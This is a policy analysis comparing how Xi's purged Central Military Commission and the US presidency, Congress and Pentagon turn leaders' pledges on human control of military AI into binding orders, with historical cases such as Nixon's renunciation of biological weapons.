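Analysts disagree about why Xi has left the commission almost empty. Hung Yao-nan, a Taiwanese political scientist, argued at a seminar reported by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that Xi is carrying the chairman responsibility system to its conclusion by turning a collective body into one where he alone decides. Hung doesn't think Xi lacks candidates. The Diplomat, as reported in IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), says that Xi has too few full generals to choose from, has to be sure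 that anyone he promotes is clean, and will probably rebuild the commission at the Party congress in 2027. The drop in promotion ceremonies gives some support for a shortage. Xi held four ceremonies to promote full generals in 2023, three in 2024 and only one in 2025, according to the Asia Society's *PLA Watch #13* (2026).

However, Xi decides who becomes a full general, so he could end that shortage. He could also pick someone already available, such as the defence minister Dong Jun, whom the Jamestown Foundation's *Defense Minister Dong Jun Leading Contender for CMC Seat* considered a likely choice. Lim wrote in August that a single Central Committee meeting could refill the commission. Xi had such a meeting two months later but didn't use it to do so. Even if he intends to rebuild the commission, he doesn't seem to be in a hurry.

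### What PLA Daily accused them of

On the day of the announcement, *PLA Daily*, the CMC's newspaper, accused Zhang and Liu of seriously trampling on the chairman responsibility system. Many commentators took this to mean that the two generals had defied Xi. Snape examined the Party's own documents and found that such an accusation can cover most of what a senior general does.

The system reserves so many decisions for the chairman that a vice-chairman could breach it by promoting a friend without approval, starting a weapons project or leaving something out of a report. Snape adds in a note that the system also covers Xi's military reforms, so an officer could be guilty of disloyalty just for questioning one.

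The Party has also applied the charge retrospectively. After Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou fell, it accused them of hollowing out the system while they were vice-chairmen under Hu Jintao. Their autonomy may have seemed legitimate at the time. Snape thinks that when the Party brings down powerful people, it adapts the rules to explain the removal and to teach everyone else what is now expected of them, rather than mainly applying clear rules impartially.

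So the accusation is poor evidence that Zhang or Liu disobeyed any particular order. The editorial's headline was about winning the war on corruption. Xinhua's English version of the September findings also doesn't mention the chairman responsibility system, though the Chinese documents may well do so.

### Why they fell

Corruption is the best-documented explanation. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that investigators found the two had accepted huge bribes for helping others win promotions. The investigators work for the CMC and no court has tested their findings, but the charge is plausible, since Guo and Xu did the same. Corruption doesn't explain the timing, though. If Zhang had been selling promotions for years, Xi either found out very late or tolerated it until something else changed.

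The change might have been in Zhang's factional power. The investigators also accused the two of forming "self-serving cliques". This is a stock charge, but Zhang's position had become unusual by the end of 2025. After He Weidong and Miao Hua were removed, Zhang was the only vice-chairman with command experience. Xi had spent a decade making sure that no vice-chairman could again run the PLA as Guo and Xu had under Hu. He could have seen Zhang as a threat even if Zhang was obedient. No public evidence shows that Zhang was building a following against Xi.

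Some analysts think the two generals argued with Xi about readiness, telling him that the PLA could not learn to fight jointly on a political timetable, including any timetable for Taiwan. Lim mentions this theory but treats the reason for the removals as uncertain, and nobody has produced a document or a named witness to support it. Zhang and Liu were the most likely to raise such an objection because they were the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. The *PLA Daily* accusation would fit the theory, since Snape's note implies that an objection can count as disloyalty, but it is broad enough to fit almost any other explanation too.

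The claim that Zhang leaked nuclear secrets to the United States, which circulated in the foreign press that January, has the least support. The published findings mention neither leaks nor Taiwan. That omission is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the Party announced the expulsions two days before Xi began his state visit to Washington, when accusing his top general of helping the Americans would have been awkward. If the case comes to trial and the court publishes its charges, they will be better evidence.

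I can only guess from outside which explanation is right, but more than one could be. A general who is rich, has many protégés and tells Xi unwelcome things gives him several reasons to act. The explanation about readiness would matter most for an AI pledge if it were true, because it would mean Xi had punished two officers for telling him what the PLA could not do.

### Can Xi remove anyone, and does that make his orders binding?

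Optimists can take the removals as proof of Xi's authority. He removed his most senior general, an ally, without visible resistance from the troops. Every officer has seen that rank and friendship with Xi offer no protection. If Xi ordered the PLA to keep a person in charge of every drone strike, a general who openly refused would be removed.

But few generals would refuse openly. Xi can punish anyone he catches, but removing Zhang doesn't help him catch a brigade commander in Xinjiang who quietly switches off the approval step. Xi has known Zhang for years and sat in meetings with him. He will never meet most of the officers who would have to follow an order on AI.

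Sceptics, however, conclude from the same events that Xi could not rely on the officers he had chosen, and presumably could not rely on what they told him either. He picked all six in 2022, after ten years as chairman, when he could choose whom he liked, and he had removed five of them within four years.

The five removals don't show that the men were ignoring Xi's orders. A general who sells promotions may obey every other order, and may be especially eager to please. Xi may also have removed some of them because they were becoming powerful, even if they had never disobeyed him. The removals do show that Xi chose badly by his own standards, and that his monitoring didn't reveal this before he appointed them.

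Xi's power to punish officers is about as strong as such a power gets, but he has had to use it so often because he found out about problems so late. The removals are also a reason to recheck the reports those officers approved. Both sides can therefore be right, since Xi can get an order issued and may still not learn whether units obey it.

### What an almost empty commission does to a pledge

The removals could in some ways make it easier for Xi to turn a pledge into an order, because no vice-chairman with his own following is left to object that a rule on autonomous weapons would make the PLA lose a war. Snape argues that the commission was already losing its ability to constrain the chairman.

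A summit commitment still has to be turned into regulations, though. For the drone rule, the Joint Staff Department would have to define what counts as approval in combat, and the Equipment Development Department would have to write the requirement into its contracts. They would probably disagree, because every safeguard adds expense or delay. A full commission could settle the dispute between the chiefs concerned. Now an acting head with no seat on the commission would have to take it to Zhang Shengmin, who has no background in operations, or to Xi. An acting head who hopes to be confirmed has little reason to start such a dispute.

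The CMC still has some of its drafting staff and can produce rules on subjects Xi cares about. It issued new disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025, after the expulsions of He and Miao. For the CMC to write rules on how the PLA's AI treats a person's approval, Xi would have to care about that subject too.

Xi has also lost military advice. Two weeks after the January announcement, the Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* found it unclear who was advising him on military affairs or running the PLA day to day, and warned of an echo chamber. Snape is less worried, because the reforms had already put more weight on expertise in the theatre commands. But by Lim's count in August, full generals led only two of the five theatres. A lieutenant general standing in for his disgraced superior may know why a proposed AI rule won't work at sea but be reluctant to tell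 Xi himself.

Specialists disagree about how long the disruption will last, according to Lim's summary of the debate. Joel Wuthnow thinks it is temporary and worries more about the late 2020s, when commanders will be better qualified but have less standing to argue with Xi. Rob Pierce expects purges to recur, and expects fear of visible failure to lead to scripted exercises and inflated reports. Christopher Nye thinks Xi will isolate officers from each other, and himself from reality, by destroying their informal networks.

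A little evidence supports Pierce's prediction. The regulations of late 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim searched *PLA Daily* and found the term for data fabrication six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. These numbers are small, and the increase may only reflect orders for the newspaper to campaign against the practice. The fear is unlikely to fade soon. By The Diplomat's count, nearly 20 full members of the Central Committee who had not been expelled missed the October 2026 meeting. They included the commander of the navy, and only three of them were formally under investigation.

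Lim's own contribution is to explain how the false reports could affect the software. A program that helps a headquarters plan a campaign is trained partly on readiness assessments, supply records and exercise results. If frightened officers have inflated these, the program will err in the same direction, and its output will carry more authority because it comes from a computer. Software that finds ships in satellite images is much less exposed, because officers don't produce the images. In some 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control, Lim found many about bad data and many about false reporting, but none that connected the two through the purges. He adds that the editors may see the connection but be unable to print it.

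### Human control without trusted humans

The removals also affect the content of the AI pledges, because promising human control means promising to rely on human commanders. In *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul used thousands of PLA procurement requests to argue that China's leaders don't fully trust the chain of command and may use AI to make up for a weak officer corps. Lim, who summarises their article, thinks the purges and the turn to AI come from the same distrust.

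*PLA Daily* keeps rejecting the idea that AI could replace commanders. By Lim's count, the number of its articles stating that the final decision belongs to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, somewhat faster than its overall coverage of AI, which grew from 967 articles to 2,513. The count comes from keyword searches and measures what the CMC allows into print, which may differ from what officers believe. Still, an order on human control would agree with what the PLA has told its officers for years.

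Xi could also use AI to check on his generals without breaking any pledge, because a system that gives him an independent estimate of a brigade's readiness still leaves every decision to a person. But only one general, an investigator, still serves with him on the Central Military Commission. The danger is that Xi may gradually come to trust the system over an acting commander who disagrees with it, and that the commander, knowing what happened to Zhang and Liu, may stop disagreeing.

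### After Xi

Xi's AI pledges are personal and not part of any treaty, and the next chairman will be as free as Xi is to withdraw any order based on them. The stronger the chairman responsibility system is, the less a successor has to bargain with others before abandoning Xi's pledges.

Xi may not leave office soon. *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports that the next Party congress is due in the second half of 2027 and that Xi, who will be 74, is widely expected to seek a fourth term. But illness or death could end his tenure earlier. If he left now, Zhang Shengmin would be the only member of the commission until the Central Committee chose a new chairman. Hu and Xi both served as vice-chairmen before they took over. No civilian holds that post now, so no obvious heir is learning how the PLA works or what Xi has promised on its behalf.

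If Xi gave up the Party leadership but stayed on as CMC chairman, as Jiang Zemin did in 2002, foreign presidents would be negotiating with a new Party leader who could not give the PLA orders. Snape notes that different people held the two posts for more than a third of the time between 1981 and 2012. Xi's own doctrine holds that one person should have both jobs, though he might make an exception for himself.

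Some Chinese promises about weapons outlast the leaders who made them. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, under Mao Zedong, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it has repeated the promise under every leader since. The promise suited a country with few warheads. It has probably also lasted because China declared it to the world as its own policy and kept printing it in white papers, so foreigners would notice if it disappeared. The Lima pledge, which China's foreign ministry published, could become a policy of this kind if the defence ministry put it in the next white paper. The military understanding that Bessent announced after Shenzhen cannot become one as things stand, because China has never published it, and Xi's successor could abandon it without changing any Chinese document.

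## How a US president's commitment reaches the Pentagon

The US constitution makes the president commander in chief, so, like Xi, he can make a promise to a foreign leader and order his armed forces to keep it without a vote. His orders go through the secretary of defence to the commanders in the field, and he can remove any of them from their posts. If Xi's control of the PLA is more direct, it is because other people in Washington can refuse to pay for what a president has promised, forbid it by law, or report publicly that nobody has done it.

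### Who can get in the way

Congress has the most power to interfere with a president's commitment. The Constitution lets it raise armies and write the rules for them, but forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so every president must keep asking it for money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than Trump requested for areas such as munitions, shipbuilding and drones.

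Congress can also legally bar a president from keeping a promise. Every year since the 2017 budget, it has forbidden the air force to deploy fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, and the defence act for 2026 moved that minimum into the permanent US Code, according to FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* A president who promised Xi a cut to 300 could not lawfully order it, while Xi could order a similar cut the next day.

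Judges rarely second-guess military operations, and presidential memoranda on national security usually end with a paragraph stating that they give nobody a right to sue. Trump's June memorandum on military AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has such a paragraph. So it is hard to see who could sue the Pentagon for ignoring what Trump said in Shenzhen.

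Auditors and reporters can't stop the Pentagon either, but they can embarrass it. The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, publicly reported that two basic documents on who was responsible for AI were still drafts in June 2024, in a report numbered for 2025. Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen counterparts at other agencies, so this check depends partly on whether the president tolerates it. The president has less control over the press. Two Pentagon officials sent senior leaders an internal memo about drones on 30 November 2026, and a reporter had published its contents by 2 December.

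A president still faces the principal-agent problem. Trump wanted American troops out of Syria and agreed in 2019 to leave about 200. James Jeffrey, his envoy for Syria, said the following year that officials had obscured the real number, which was much larger. The officers and diplomats involved thought the troops were useful, just as a PLA officer might think a drone without an approval step was useful.

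### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is the best American example of a president taking a weapon away from his own forces. On 25 November 1969, after a review that took most of the year, he signed NSDM 35, a written order that ended the offensive programme and allowed only defensive research, according to the National Security Archive. He announced the decision the same day, so the link between the pledge and the order was clear.

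The Pentagon took about six weeks to pass the order on. On 9 January 1970 it told the six laboratories at Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland, to list all their biological agents and munitions. This account comes from Robert Andrews, an adviser to the Pentagon's general counsel, who later spoke to the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies.

But Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins, the nonliving poisons that living things produce, so officials could argue over whether they were biological or chemical weapons. The White House settled the question with a second announcement on 14 February, and the Pentagon told the laboratories to add toxins to their lists. This took less than three months, even though scientists could define toxins fairly precisely. Settling the meaning of "major military action", one of the phrases Bessent used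 after Shenzhen, would take longer because the term is less precise.

The army destroyed its stocks of biological weapons between 1971 and 1973. In 1972 the United States joined more than a hundred other countries in signing a treaty that banned them, and in 1990 a federal law made it a crime to possess them. The treaty and the law meant that a president could no longer reverse Nixon's decision alone, as Nixon himself could have done at first.

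It helped that the army was giving up little. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would have preferred to keep some biological weapons, but the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and commanders had never relied on germs that might drift back over their own troops. AI is much more central to what the Pentagon and the PLA want.

### The toxin in the CIA's laboratory

Fort Detrick also held poisons for the CIA. The CIA kept them for five years after Nixon ordered them destroyed, according to the hearing summary from AARC, an archive that publishes the Senate committee's reports. The best known was shellfish toxin, a tiny amount of which can kill a person.

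The CIA's leaders had heard about the order. The first exhibit on the Church Committee's list is a memorandum to the CIA's director, Richard Helms, from his head of covert operations, Thomas Karamessines, dated two days after the announcement on toxins. The list also includes two sheets of paper, dated two days after the memorandum, that the committee's investigators recorded as found with the toxin.

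Nathan Gordon, who ran the laboratory as head of the CIA's chemistry branch until April 1970, told the Church Committee that it had accepted the agency's stockpile of 5 grams. He testified that nobody had ever told him that the director or the head of covert operations wanted the stockpile destroyed.

Senators rightly treated this as disobedience to a president. But if Gordon was telling the truth, nobody in the laboratory decided to defy Nixon, because the order never got from the director's office to the people who had the vials. Gordon had an obvious reason to say this, which was to avoid blame. Still, an order from Xi could fail to reach a missile brigade in the same way, and it would have to pass through many more layers of command.

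The Church Committee (1975) questioned Helms and Karamessines in public on 17 September 1975. CIA staff appear to have found the toxin earlier that year while searching the agency's records for the investigators, so the inquiry exposed it without having looked for it. The Senate had set up the committee in response to newspaper reports about spying on Americans. Time reported that William Colby, the CIA's director by then, said that as far as he knew nobody had used the poisons, but that he couldn't rule it out because the agency had kept so few records.

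This record is mixed on how well a pledge can be checked. Five years is about as long as Xi took to start acting on some of the Rocket Force's procurement offences. The Pentagon's inventory could not locate what had moved to another agency, and no foreign government could have found 5 grams of material. The American system did better afterwards. Officials had to answer questions in public, and anyone can still read their answers, whereas China released a short announcement about bribes after the trials of its two former defence ministers.

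### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on military AI is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Unlike the CMC's Work Rules, it is available for anyone to download.

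The directive does not ban such weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version when the Pentagon released it, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense (2023)). Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. People who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to the text reproduced in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules.

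The directive's central requirement is that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate", and a commander may satisfy the requirement by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. Bessent's broadest version of the Shenzhen understanding, that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, would go beyond American policy unless the commander's decision to release the weapon counts as involvement. His narrowest version, that a human must launch any major operation, would require nothing new of the Pentagon.

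NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to issue a new version of the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never before had a fixed revision schedule. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul. No new version seems to be public three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

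Outsiders know much less about how the Pentagon uses the directive than about what it contains. DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking how the senior reviews were going and got little in reply. A Chinese official who reads the directive therefore can't tell which weapons have passed its reviews.

### Nuclear weapons: a memorandum and a law

The fates of two American texts from late 2024 show how much it matters whether a rule comes from a president or from Congress. Biden signed the first, National Security Memorandum 25 on AI in national security, in October, three weeks before the Lima meeting. Guidance published with it barred agencies from removing people from any step critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

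The word "informing" made this stronger than the Lima pledge, because it could have applied to software in early-warning centres. But NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" less than twenty months after he signed it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses what remained about civil liberties as lip service. NSPM-11 also promised a classified annex, which may well contain a nuclear rule, but foreign governments couldn't rely on that rule because they can't read it.

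A section of Congress's defence act of 23 December 2024, still in force, says that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons (quoted from CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code). The act became law five weeks after the Lima summit, but both houses had been working on it since the spring, so the summit probably had little influence on it.

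Even so, the section is weak. It states a policy but sets no penalty, and AGORA lists it under the title "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion. It also protects the steps after the president's decision, not the information he bases it on.

Congress is now considering a stronger version. In June 2026 the Senate's armed services committee approved a draft defence bill that would flatly prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft omits one senator's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. For conventional weapons, it would turn the directive's review process into law and require that operators be able to intervene, that each system record how it selected its targets, and that the Pentagon keep a register of failures and near misses.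 The committee also wants the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons as much as possible.

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's version had got no further than committee. The Senate's provisions are not binding until the two houses agree on a text and the president signs it.

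### What the Pentagon refused Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, shows that the department will not accept a supplier's limits on how it uses AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, The Next Web reported in October 2026. NSPM-11 similarly requires contracts with every supplier to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval.

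The Pentagon set its own limits on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, but it objects to a supplier setting them. That objection would not apply to a president's order or an act of Congress. Refusing a supplier's limits still removes one possible safeguard for a pledge, because a company with limits in its contract would have had a reason to object when a unit crossed them.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, after a court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A Chinese drone maker has no comparable way to challenge the CMC.

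### From rules to practice

The Pentagon is better at issuing AI rules than at carrying them out. In 2022 it set itself 64 tasks for the responsible use of AI. By April 2026 it had not finished 29 of them, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), which summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The Pentagon had aimed to finish 76 per cent by the end of the 2025 budget year, but had reached about 55 per cent. The division that coordinates the work had filled three of its ten posts.

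The GAO also found that the Pentagon was counting finished tasks without measuring whether its AI had become more trustworthy. A PLA unit that reports how many lectures it has held on human control would be doing much the same.

The people who test weapons are short of capacity too. In February 2026 the Pentagon's independent testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one fast-track route for buying weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Senate draft would have this office check autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds.

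It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued any instruction to carry out the Shenzhen understanding. The memo that leaked in early December went to combatant commanders and others eleven days after the summit, but it concerns a different project, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September to bring the military's drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Her account doesn't mention Shenzhen or human control. In public, American officers' superiors have said about as much to them about using more AI as Xi said to the PLA in July.

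### The two systems side by side

| | Xi and the PLA | The president and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Did the pledge cover the military? | Yes at Lima; China has not confirmed it for Shenzhen | Yes at Lima; by Bessent's account, yes at Shenzhen |
| Did it become an order? | No public order on AI | Public rules exist, but both the directive and the 2024 law have other origins |
| Did units comply? | Little public evidence on AI | Auditors found the Pentagon's AI plan well behind schedule |
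| Could the leader tell? | Mostly through people inside the PLA | Also through auditors, Congress and the press |
| Could outsiders tell? | Hardly | They can read many of the rules but not inspect the weapons |
| Speed | One man can settle it | As fast for a memorandum; slow where it needs money or law |
| Durability | Until Xi or a successor changes his mind | Until the next president, or until Congress changes the law |

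### Why China could be faster

The best evidence that China moves faster than the US is how the two countries reorganise their forces. Xi overhauled the PLA's departments and regions in about a month. Hegseth's single new command is supposed to start work by October 2027, a year after he announced it, and setting it up properly requires an act of Congress. This comparison somewhat overstates China's speed, since the Party had announced its plans for military reform more than two years before Xi carried them out.

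A limit on AI weapons might well need both money and new institutions. If Xi wanted jam-resistant radio links on every drone so that a person could approve each strike, he could move the money himself. Trump would have to persuade the committees that write the Pentagon's budget, and a senator with a drone factory in his state might prefer to spend the money on more drones. Trump's critics could also attack the limit as a concession to Beijing, while Xi has no critics who can make that kind of attack in public.

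But Congress slows a president down less than its formal powers suggest. According to the leaked memo, if Congress doesn't pass a law for the new command, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". And a restriction on how units use weapons they already own needs no money or new command. Nixon's ban reached the army's laboratories in 45 days. A president who wanted human approval for every strike could order that just as fast, so China has almost no speed advantage for this kind of pledge.

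### Why American commitments can last longer

A president's word alone lasts no longer than Xi's, and perhaps not as long. American voters can replace the commander in chief every four years. Biden's memorandum stayed in force for only about sixteen months after he left office, so a Chinese planner would have been wrong to rely on it.

Even a treaty does not fully secure an American commitment, because a president can withdraw from it without a vote in Congress. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences this way in 2002, and Trump left two more arms-control agreements in 2019 and 2020. Chinese officials remember these withdrawals and can fairly question whether an American signature should reassure them.

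Ordinary domestic law is more durable. A president needs majorities in both houses of Congress to go below 400 missiles, and members from the states where the missiles are based will fight him. The ban on biological weapons would be even harder to undo. A president can still interpret a law narrowly or claim that it intrudes on his powers as commander in chief, but officers who follow him may have to answer to a congressional committee, and perhaps to a later administration's prosecutors. PLA officers don't face that risk when they carry out Xi's change of mind.

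American rules are also easier to track from abroad than Chinese ones. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) explained NSPM-11 to Chinese readers nineteen days after Trump signed it. American specialists have no similar Chinese document to study and have to count phrases in *PLA Daily* instead. So if both countries broke the same pledge, Beijing would probably learn of the American breach from an American newspaper before Washington learned of the Chinese one. That gives China some reason to want a written agreement and the Pentagon some reason to resist one.

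The advantage mostly disappears when the question is what a particular weapon does. According to Just Security, a law journal, people who debate "autonomous weapons" don't agree on what the term means. A Chinese attaché who had read the directive still couldn't tell whether an American drone complied with it, and an American would have the same trouble checking a Chinese drone. The records of target selection in the Senate draft would help American auditors check compliance, but China would see only what the Americans chose to publish.

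If Trump wanted the Shenzhen understanding to outlast him, the defence bill would be the obvious place for it. One paragraph could specify which military decisions must involve a person and what that person has to do. The White House would first have to choose among Bessent's three versions.
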